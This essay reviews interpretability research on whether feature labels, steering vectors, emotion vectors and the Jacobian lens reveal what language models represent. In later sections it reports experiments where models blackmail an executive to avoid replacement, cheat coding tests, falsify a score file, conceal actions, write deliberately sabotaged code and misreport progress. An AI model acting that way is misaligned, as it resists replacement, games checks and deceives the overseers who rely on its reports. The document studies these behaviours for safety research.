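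The paper takes its title from a different feature, number 30028 in layer 29. Its label is "references to coffee", but it is active on the token "coff", which also begins the word "coffin". Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model continued with "coffin" when unsteered and with "casket" when the feature was strongly suppressed.

This feature's inputs and output effects are consistent with each other but not with the label. Ronge and colleagues count this against the claim that SAEs find features resembling human concepts. It certainly counts against the label, but the feature is easy to describe as "the token 'coff'". The labelling system had labelled a feature in layer 1 "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", so it had caught a similar pattern elsewhere.

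The steered model avoided the word "coffin" but still described people lowering a "casket" into the ground. The feature therefore seems to affect the choice of word, while the idea of a coffin depends on something else. The layer 18 feature gave a different result. The team suppressed it on a prompt about a part of Swedish breakfasts that comes mainly from Brazil. The model's continuation changed from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural" and went on to vitamins and protein, so the subject of coffee disappeared along with the word. A single continuation is weak evidence, but repeated comparisons of this kind could separate a label for a word from a label for a thing.

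A steering experiment can seem to confirm a wrong label. Another feature was labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts". When the team amplified it on a sentence about a country in North Africa, the model's answer changed from Algeria to Morocco, which fits the label. But the feature was also active on words such as "morsel" and "morals", and amplifying it on "My day starts" made the model write "in the morning".

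Labels were also a poor guide to how features differed. More than 150 features across the 32 layers had labels that mention coffee, including five in layer 18. The team chose ten words or phrases to fit each of these five labels and measured how active all five features were on each list. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists. One of the five, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on "coffee" by itself but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". In other layers, three features labelled "references to coffee" differed in both their activity and their effects. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on nearly 97% of all tokens.

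The effects of steering depended on its strength. On the prompt "My favorite sport is", weak steering with a tennis feature changed the answer from baseball to soccer, and steering twice as strong changed it to tennis. Steering with a feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5. At 6 and 8 it produced hot tea first and coffee only afterwards, and at 8 the grammar began to fail. Amplifying a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength the team reported. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to cause chaos in early layers and did little in late ones.

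Ronge and colleagues conclude that SAEs can find meaningful features and steering can work, but neither is reliable enough for safety-critical use. They recommend focusing first on what changing a feature does and how predictable the effects are, and less on what the feature represents. They compare this to approving a drug based on patient outcomes without knowing every pathway it affects in the body.

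Their evidence supports the warning better than it supports any estimate of how often labels fail. They chose their examples by hand and did not claim the examples were representative. They published one continuation per setting, and the model picks words partly at random, so the switch from baseball to soccer may have nothing to do with tennis. Still, anyone who wants to use labels for safety has to explain how they would recognise the "Morocco" feature in advance.

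### Steering against simpler methods

If labelled features give people control over a model, steering with them should compare well with other ways of controlling it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison on two sizes of Gemma 2. They took concepts from public lists of SAE labels, 500 for each task, and used each method to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($u$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

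$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/u}$$

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that only repeats "coffee" gets 0.

Simply asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning, which means training the model further on examples. SAEs were not competitive. They also did poorly in a second test, which asked how well each method could detect a concept in a text. Some of the texts in that test used a related word in a different sense. Among the best detectors was a very simple one, the difference in means:

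$$w = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

Here $h^+$ stands for activations on texts with the concept and $h^-$ for activations on texts without it. With this method, the researcher picks a concept and then builds a direction for it, whereas an SAE supplies a direction and someone then has to find a concept that fits it.

*AxBench* tests an SAE feature and its label together. If someone steers the "coff" feature to get text about coffee, a poor result may be due entirely to the label.

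Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal along these lines in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced machine-written labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They matched features to tags by comparing how often each feature was active on posts with and without the tag. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering came close to the score that *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, a form of finetuning that uses less compute. SAE steering still scored below prompting.

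The result doesn't overturn the ranking. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier to include. The LoRA score came from the older and probably harder set of concepts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen selected their best matches, while their comparison group of 100 randomly chosen features with the standard labels did about as badly as features did in *AxBench*.

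Jørgensen and Hansen's selection included a check on each feature's effect on the output, and removing that check lowered performance only modestly. For these features, a label based on inputs was a good guide to what the feature did. This is compatible with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that such labels often miss a feature's effects, because they sampled features at random, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept those that best matched a tag. A researcher can probably find many features that do what their labels suggest, but shouldn't expect it of a feature picked from a database.

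Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can confirm a label as the "ground truth". The "Morocco" feature is a counterexample, at least for steering on a single prompt.

### An effect through an unused pathway

An intervention can mislead even when it produces exactly the expected output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this happens with swaps along a direction, or a group of directions, that researchers found by searching for one that had the desired effect when changed.

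A network with three hidden units shows the problem. For an input $x$, let $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and let the output be $2h_2 + h_3$. The network passes its input to the output only through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ carries the same information but has no connection to the output, while $h_2$ is connected with a weight of 2 but is always zero.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on the input 1 and swaps in values from a run on the input 3, along a diagonal direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two units sum to 1 in the first run and 3 in the second, so the swap adds 1 to each unit to raise the sum by 2.

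| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, with $h_3$ swapped | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, with the diagonal swapped | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last two rows have the same output, which matches what the label "the value of the input" predicts. But the diagonal works by sending information from a unit that does nothing through a unit that the network never uses. The experimenter can expose this by swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, since neither swap changes the output. Makelov and colleagues reported similar cases in GPT-2, including on the task of identifying which of two named people received an object.

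In a January 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first point has some merit. In GPT-2, each layer has a stage with 3,072 units that feeds into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions at that stage have no effect on what comes next. Almost any direction found there will have a part that does nothing, so having such a part can't be enough to make a direction an illusion. Makelov and colleagues' example still shows that an intervention can produce the right output without working through the right route.

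An SAE feature is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because the SAE is trained to reconstruct activations without regard to their effects on the output. Steering brings back some of the risk, since raising a feature far beyond its normal range may activate later parts of the network that the feature never reaches in ordinary use. Replacing the feature's value with one from its normal range makes this less likely. Experimenters can also check whether the later activations resemble those the model has when it reads about the subject named in the label.

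### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It separates claims about what goes together, claims about what happens on average when someone changes something, and claims about what *would* have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next kind. For a feature labelled "coffee", the scheme gives roughly the following:

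| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on texts about coffee | Activation records on new texts |
| Raising the feature makes the model write about coffee | Steering, for the kinds of prompt tested |
| On this prompt, the model would not have written "coffee" without the feature | Ablation on this prompt, with an account of what stays fixed |
| This is *the* mechanism behind the model's talk of coffee | Tests that rule out other routes |
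| The model represents coffee with this feature | Transfer to new kinds of text, effects limited to coffee, and sensible interaction with the model's other computations |

Joshi and colleagues say that a successful steering experiment identifies a "control handle". The steering direction may combine several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the effect may not come from the model's natural computation.

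An experimenter can run the same prompt through a neural network twice with the same random seed and change only the feature, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient a drug and also withhold it. The view that claims about a particular case are very hard to verify therefore seems too pessimistic for neural networks. The hard part is deciding what to hold fixed, because later layers may compensate for an ablation.

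Joshi and colleagues also compared wording with evidence in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In about half, the wording could suggest more than the method supported. A typical example is saying that a model "encodes" something that researchers have only decoded. Claude Opus 4.5 did the initial coding, and seven language models repeated it with moderate agreement. The estimate of about half depends on treating words such as "represents" as strong causal claims, even where researchers use them loosely. Joshi and colleagues stress that it measures the risk of misreading and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

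### Why one output fits several labels

Their table of evidence treats claims about representation as a demanding kind of causal claim. Better causal evidence does help establish what a feature represents, because an intervention can show that the model uses the feature, which most theories of content require, and can rule out labels that predict the wrong output. The "casket" result counts against "coffins" as the label for the layer 29 feature, and the "morning" result counts against "Morocco".

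A feature can cause a model to write about something without representing it. For example, a feature that makes a model write "coffee" may represent the drink or the word, or it may just be a late step in producing the word. Steering the feature would put "coffee" in the output in all three cases, so that result doesn't show which description is correct.

A label for a behaviour can also be ambiguous between writing about the behaviour and engaging in it. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that steering a feature labelled as being about discrimination may affect what a model writes on the subject without making it more or less discriminatory in a predictable way. Similarly, amplifying a "deception" feature could produce stories about liars or lies to the user, and an experimenter who scores the output only by whether it concerns deception can't distinguish the two. The same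 ambiguity applies to features labelled with emotions.

A more informative test measures effects that don't involve the word. Suppose a model reads that a woman drank something at midnight and has to predict whether she will sleep well. The experimenter sets a coffee feature to the value it had on a text about espresso. If the feature represents coffee, the model should become more likely to predict a bad night, even if "coffee" never appears in its answer. If the feature only helps to produce the word, the prediction should stay about the same. The experimenter could then try the value from a text about decaffeinated coffee to test whether "coffee" or "caffeine" is the better label.

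Each such test rules out some labels, but no series of tests is guaranteed to leave only one. For example, the AND and OR readings of Block's logic gate predict the same voltages after every intervention. A feature inside a language model is connected to words, which rules out many rival readings, but no intervention can distinguish between two labels that imply the same activity and the same effects.

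## Psychological labels on current models

Amplifying a "fear" feature may make a model write as a frightened person would, but this doesn't show that the model is in a state like fear. This distinction matters a great deal for two studies Anthropic published in 2026, one on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other on what Claude models have "on their mind" but don't write. Both have much better evidence than a typical feature label, and most of the criticism is about their choice of words.

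### Vectors built from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with a list of 171 emotion words and built a direction, or vector, for each one. Unlike the labels on SAE features, the words came first:

1. The team had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, so each emotion had 1,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
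2. They ran the model on the stories and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which is a version of the difference in means.
4. They removed the main directions of variation in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of patterns unrelated to emotion.

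The stories for each emotion cover the same topics, so subtracting the average across emotions removes the effect of topic. It can't remove anything else that regularly accompanies a particular emotion, and Sofroniew and colleagues expect some of these confounds to remain.

One test of the vectors used a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants more. When the dose in the message was 8,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers. Only one digit had changed, and the user sounded happy in both versions, so the vector can't have been responding to frightened language.

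The arrangement of the emotion vectors is weaker evidence. Their main axis of variation correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is, but Sofroniew and colleagues say they would expect a simple model of word meanings to have a similar structure.

### Whose fear it is

An "afraid" label on a vector could mean that the model represents the concept of fear, that it represents a particular character's fear, or that it is in a fear-like state. A novelist writing about a frightened child uses the concept of fear and keeps track of the child's fear, but she needn't be afraid herself. Sofroniew and colleagues make a similar comparison, describing the Assistant, the persona that answers users, as a character the model is writing about.

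The Tylenol message supports the view that the "terrified" vector represents the concept of terror. The vector is active on the user's words, although the user isn't frightened and the Assistant hasn't replied yet. Nobody in the conversation has expressed terror, but fear is relevant to the situation. The paper describes the vectors in general as tracking whichever emotion concept matters for the current text and the words about to follow.

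To find out how the vectors relate to characters, the team used prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's. Activity at the end of the user's message was almost uncorrelated (0.11) with activity at the colon just before the reply. Activity at the colon predicted activity during the reply (0.87) better than the user's message did (0.59). The same vectors therefore seem to track the user's emotion during the user's turn and the Assistant's during its own.

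The model keeps track of who feels what. If a text said that one person was calm and another was not, the "calm" vector became active again in later layers when a pronoun referred to the calm person. But the vector doesn't identify that person. When the team built new vectors from dialogues, they found one set for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other speaker's emotions. Replacing the human and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar vectors. The team found no set specific to the Assistant, though they can't rule one out.

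The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character had an emotion but might be hiding it or talking about something else. The classifier picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues and did not treat it as a detector of lasting emotion.

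A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. A language model may not need to keep a representation of sadness active, because at each token it can use what it computed for earlier ones. This is a good reason not to require a constantly active "sad" vector before saying that a model is in a sad state, but it isn't evidence that the model is in one.

### What "functional emotions" claims

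The study tested steering in a blackmail scenario and a coding task. In the blackmail scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns that a new system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. In the coding task, the model could pass every test only by writing code that exploited a pattern in the test data. The table gives the results of adding or subtracting a vector at 5% of the average size of the model's activations.

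| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotion in general doesn't explain the increase.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions". They define these as patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, which the model produces through its representations of emotion concepts. They recommend taking their results as evidence that the model represents such concepts and that the concepts affect its behaviour, not as evidence that it feels anything. Their definition therefore requires the "desperate" vector to represent a concept that has a causal role, but not to be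 a state of desperation.

The phrase suggests more than its definition does. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) take it to mean that Claude has internal states that function like emotions, and they dispute this. They argue that an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how a person processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They find partial support for the first function in Claude but think the vectors affect its output only as any other piece of context would. They conclude that the vectors are better described as representations of emotion concepts than as emotions.

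This is very close to what Sofroniew and colleagues recommend. The two papers largely agree about what the vectors are but disagree about whether "functional emotion" is a fair name for the result.

Two of the psychologists' arguments are weaker than their conclusion. The first is that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. But averaging 1,200 stories produces one vector per word no matter how much the individual cases vary, so the consistency comes partly from the method. The second is that Claude's attention doesn't narrow. But as they note, the study measured what the model wrote and preferred, which leaves open whether its processing changed. A transformer's attention depends on its activations, so steering could alter it. An experimenter could check whether a model steered toward "afraid"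 attends more to the threats in a passage, and whether the change outlasts the steering. A positive result would be better evidence for a fear-like state than an increase in blackmail.

### "Desperate" or "out of options"

The concept label can also be disputed. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) sets out the rival hypothesis that the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories would partly align with these features. On this view, steering toward "desperate" works because the vector is a proxy for something like "no acceptable options left".

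The way the team built the vectors gives this hypothesis some support, because they prompted the model to write stories that conveyed the emotion through several means, including the character's situation. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the "surprised" vector became very active when the Assistant noticed that a contract the user had mentioned wasn't attached. They suggest this vector may respond broadly to violated assumptions, which is a description of a situation.

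Peiris draws most of her evidence from Anthropic's safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the report's experiments, steering toward negative emotions made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while steering toward positive emotions had the opposite effect. Steering toward "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect as steering toward "paranoia". She thinks both put the model in a cautious, risk-aware context. This is her best evidence, since a theory about emotions gives no obvious reason to group the two together. The result is also relevant to Goldenberg and Gross's objection, because a change in how much a model deliberates is a change in its processing as well as its output.

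Peiris's other evidence is less convincing. On an impossible proof, the "desperate" vector became more active while the model was failing and less active when it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then became more active as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong answer anomalous for an emotion, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe to be right. She also points out that steering toward "desperate" increased cheating without making the model's writing sound desperate. This suggests that the vector does more than set a tone, but desperation could still be the cause, since a desperate person can write calmly.

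Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions. The safety report analyses these episodes with SAE features such as "strategic manipulation" and gives no results for emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were flat while those features were strongly active, anyone monitoring only the emotion vectors would miss the concealment. She also suggests checking whether SAE features associated with cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does.

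Both tests are worth running, but flat readings during concealment wouldn't show that "desperate" is the wrong label for its vector when the vector is active. To show that, a researcher needs texts in which desperation is present without a lack of options, or the reverse. For example, a chess player who is winning easily may have only one legal move and not mind, while someone whose child is missing may be desperate but still have many things left to try.

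### Labels that come from the method

The emotion team chose its 171 words before looking inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the Jacobian lens, which doesn't require researchers to choose words. The lens finds one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary, based on how that direction affects what the model later writes.

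Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the activations in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the last layer changes when an experimenter slightly changes each number in layer $\ell$. The team averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

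They then multiplied $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the vector for one token.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. On average, a small increase in the first raises the later score for "France" by half as much, and a small increase in the second lowers it by a fifth as much. The "France" vector is then (0.5, −0.2). If the activations at some token are (4, 1), the reading for "France" is 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.8. The lens computes this reading for every token in the vocabulary, adjusts the scale and ranks the results.

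The label "France" means exactly that strengthening this direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token "France" now or later. No one had to read passages and think of a name, which leaves less room for wishful mnemonics. The effect is averaged over prompts because a direction might promote "France" in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

The labels also have limitations. Each is a single token, so the idea of a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model) appears as "prompt" and "injection", which a reader has to put together. A concept without a one-token name may not appear clearly. The team also couldn't interpret some of the readouts.

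Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any layer. They say it contains what the model can report, hold in mind and reason with, a claim that goes well beyond what the labels mean.

### Swapping France for China

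The team tested the claim by swapping one concept for another inside the model. If the activations contain 3 units of the "France" vector and 0.5 units of the "China" vector, the swap changes these amounts to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the part of the activations at right angles to both vectors unchanged. When the team made this swap in several prompts about France, the model gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese and the continent as Asia.

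Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents this example and adds that the currency became the yuan. The swap worked less consistently in the systematic test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. It made the correct new answer the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when the team doubled the swap's strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

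Other swaps tested steps that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens readout of its middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. A direction that only promoted the word "ant" would not have changed the answer in this way. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

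The "spider" vector might already contain some of the answer "8", so the team also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the answer.

Another possibility is that any representation of spiders would have worked as well. The team built vectors for the same concepts by averaging activations on suitable prompts instead of using the lens, then split each vector into the parts inside and outside the J-space. They also made every swap with the lens vectors for comparison.

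| What the team swapped | New item among the top five when the model names what it "thought of" | New answer on top in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the other vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the other vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space had most of the effect, though it accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variation for the naming task and 10% to 15% for the two-step questions.

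### Whether the method assumes its result

The term "global workspace" in the study's title comes from a theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a channel that all the processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. But their paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026).

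The writer and consciousness researcher Erik Hoel objects to the name in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. The lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model will say, so it is no surprise that the model can report them. Hoel thinks the other supposed signs of a workspace, such as use in reasoning, naturally accompany reportability. He adds that the team dropped the parts of the theory that would exclude language models, including separate modules and feedback between them. In his view, the data would also fit the name "inner monologue" or a plain description of activity gradually turning into output.

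The team concedes part of this, saying that the lens should be related to report by construction. But the definition doesn't guarantee that a direction promoting "spider" will also be the one the model uses to look up the number of legs. If it guaranteed such results, the swaps wouldn't have failed in 116 of 192 trials.

An experiment with Spanish text addresses Hoel's account more directly. "Spanish" appeared in the readout on every task the team tried. Replacing it with "French" made the model call the passage French and changed its example of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. So the model can have a reportable representation and not rely on it for a given task, which Hoel's account doesn't explain. The label "Spanish" also can't mean that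 this direction is the model's only representation of the language, because the model kept writing Spanish after the swap.

Hoel's criticism of "ignition" holds up better. In the theory, information enters the workspace suddenly, when the brain settles on one interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activations varied smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they switched sharply to one country or the other. The team measured the switch without the lens, so the lens didn't create it. Hoel says the result shows only a model committing to an interpretation, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer the grander term "ignition".

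*Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter post, includes two more of Hoel's complaints: that an older technique called the logit lens, which applies $W_U$ directly to the middle layers, already finds much of the same structure, and that the team drew the boundaries of the workspace after seeing the data. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both points, though they found the logit lens less reliable, especially in earlier layers. Hoel's objections weaken the case for the name "global workspace" more than the case for labels such as "France" and "spider".

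Anthropic also invited *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), in which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are much more willing to accept the name. They helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, and they call the finding a landmark. They hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, a condition that a machine could meet. Hoel regards a theory that rests on reportability alone as trivial, so part of this disagreement is about the theory, and no experiment on Claude will settle that part.

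Dehaene and Naccache still list differences between Claude and the brain. It has no body, no lasting memory of events, and little of the feedback that sustains activity in the human workspace. They also doubted that a workspace could hold 25 concepts when human working memory holds three or four. Gurnee and colleagues then found that the words cluster into about six coherent ideas. The blended country names were also added after the neuroscientists' first draft. Such exchanges make the commentary less independent than an ordinary review, but they led to tests that could have contradicted Gurnee and colleagues' claims.

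Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which outsiders can download. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* also works through a small example on an open model. Replication matters because outsiders can't inspect Claude. It answers the worry that the results depend on Anthropic's models or tools, but not Hoel's objection, since he would expect other models to have reportable representations too.

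### From a word to a thought

Anthropic tells general readers that when one of these patterns is active in a model, the word is "on its mind". It also describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to improve a system's performance, falsified the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens readout as the model typed the false values, and Anthropic says the lens reveals the model's intentions.

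Another of Anthropic's examples shows why this doesn't follow. In a version of the blackmail scenario, "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the readout while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails about the affair, but the released Sonnet 4.5 never threatens blackmail in this scenario. The words presumably reflected what the emails made possible, not a plan. "Manipulation" could similarly reflect an intention, a description of what the model was doing, or a judgement that it was wrong. Chalmers's point about *kill* and *humans* applies here, because a list of active concepts doesn't show the model's attitude to them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives only a flat list, which can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related.

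Interventions can narrow the possibilities. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared as the model read the emails. When the team removed the directions for these and similar words, the model did sometimes threaten blackmail. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on treating the scenario as staged, a much more specific finding than the presence of the words.

Comparison with an unmodified model also helps in interpreting labels. Anthropic researchers trained one model to write subtly sabotaged code. On an ordinary coding request, "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its readout at the start of the reply, though the reply looked unremarkable. Nothing similar appeared in an unmodified model, so the words are connected with the sabotage training. They might still represent the kind of character the model has learned to play, as a novelist represents a fraud, rather than a plan to sabotage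 this particular code.

For some traits this distinction matters less. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted its work to ask for them. They tested it, without asking for any reflection, on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Average dishonesty, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the readout. Removing the directions for 176 such words from the trained model raised its dishonesty score to 0.22, while removing them from the original model changed nothing.

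Here, representing honesty helped make the model's reports more honest, and a progress report that admits the invented bug is honest whatever else is happening inside the model. Fear is different, because on Goldenberg and Gross's account a model could write everything a frightened person would write and still not be afraid if the way it processed the threat had not changed.
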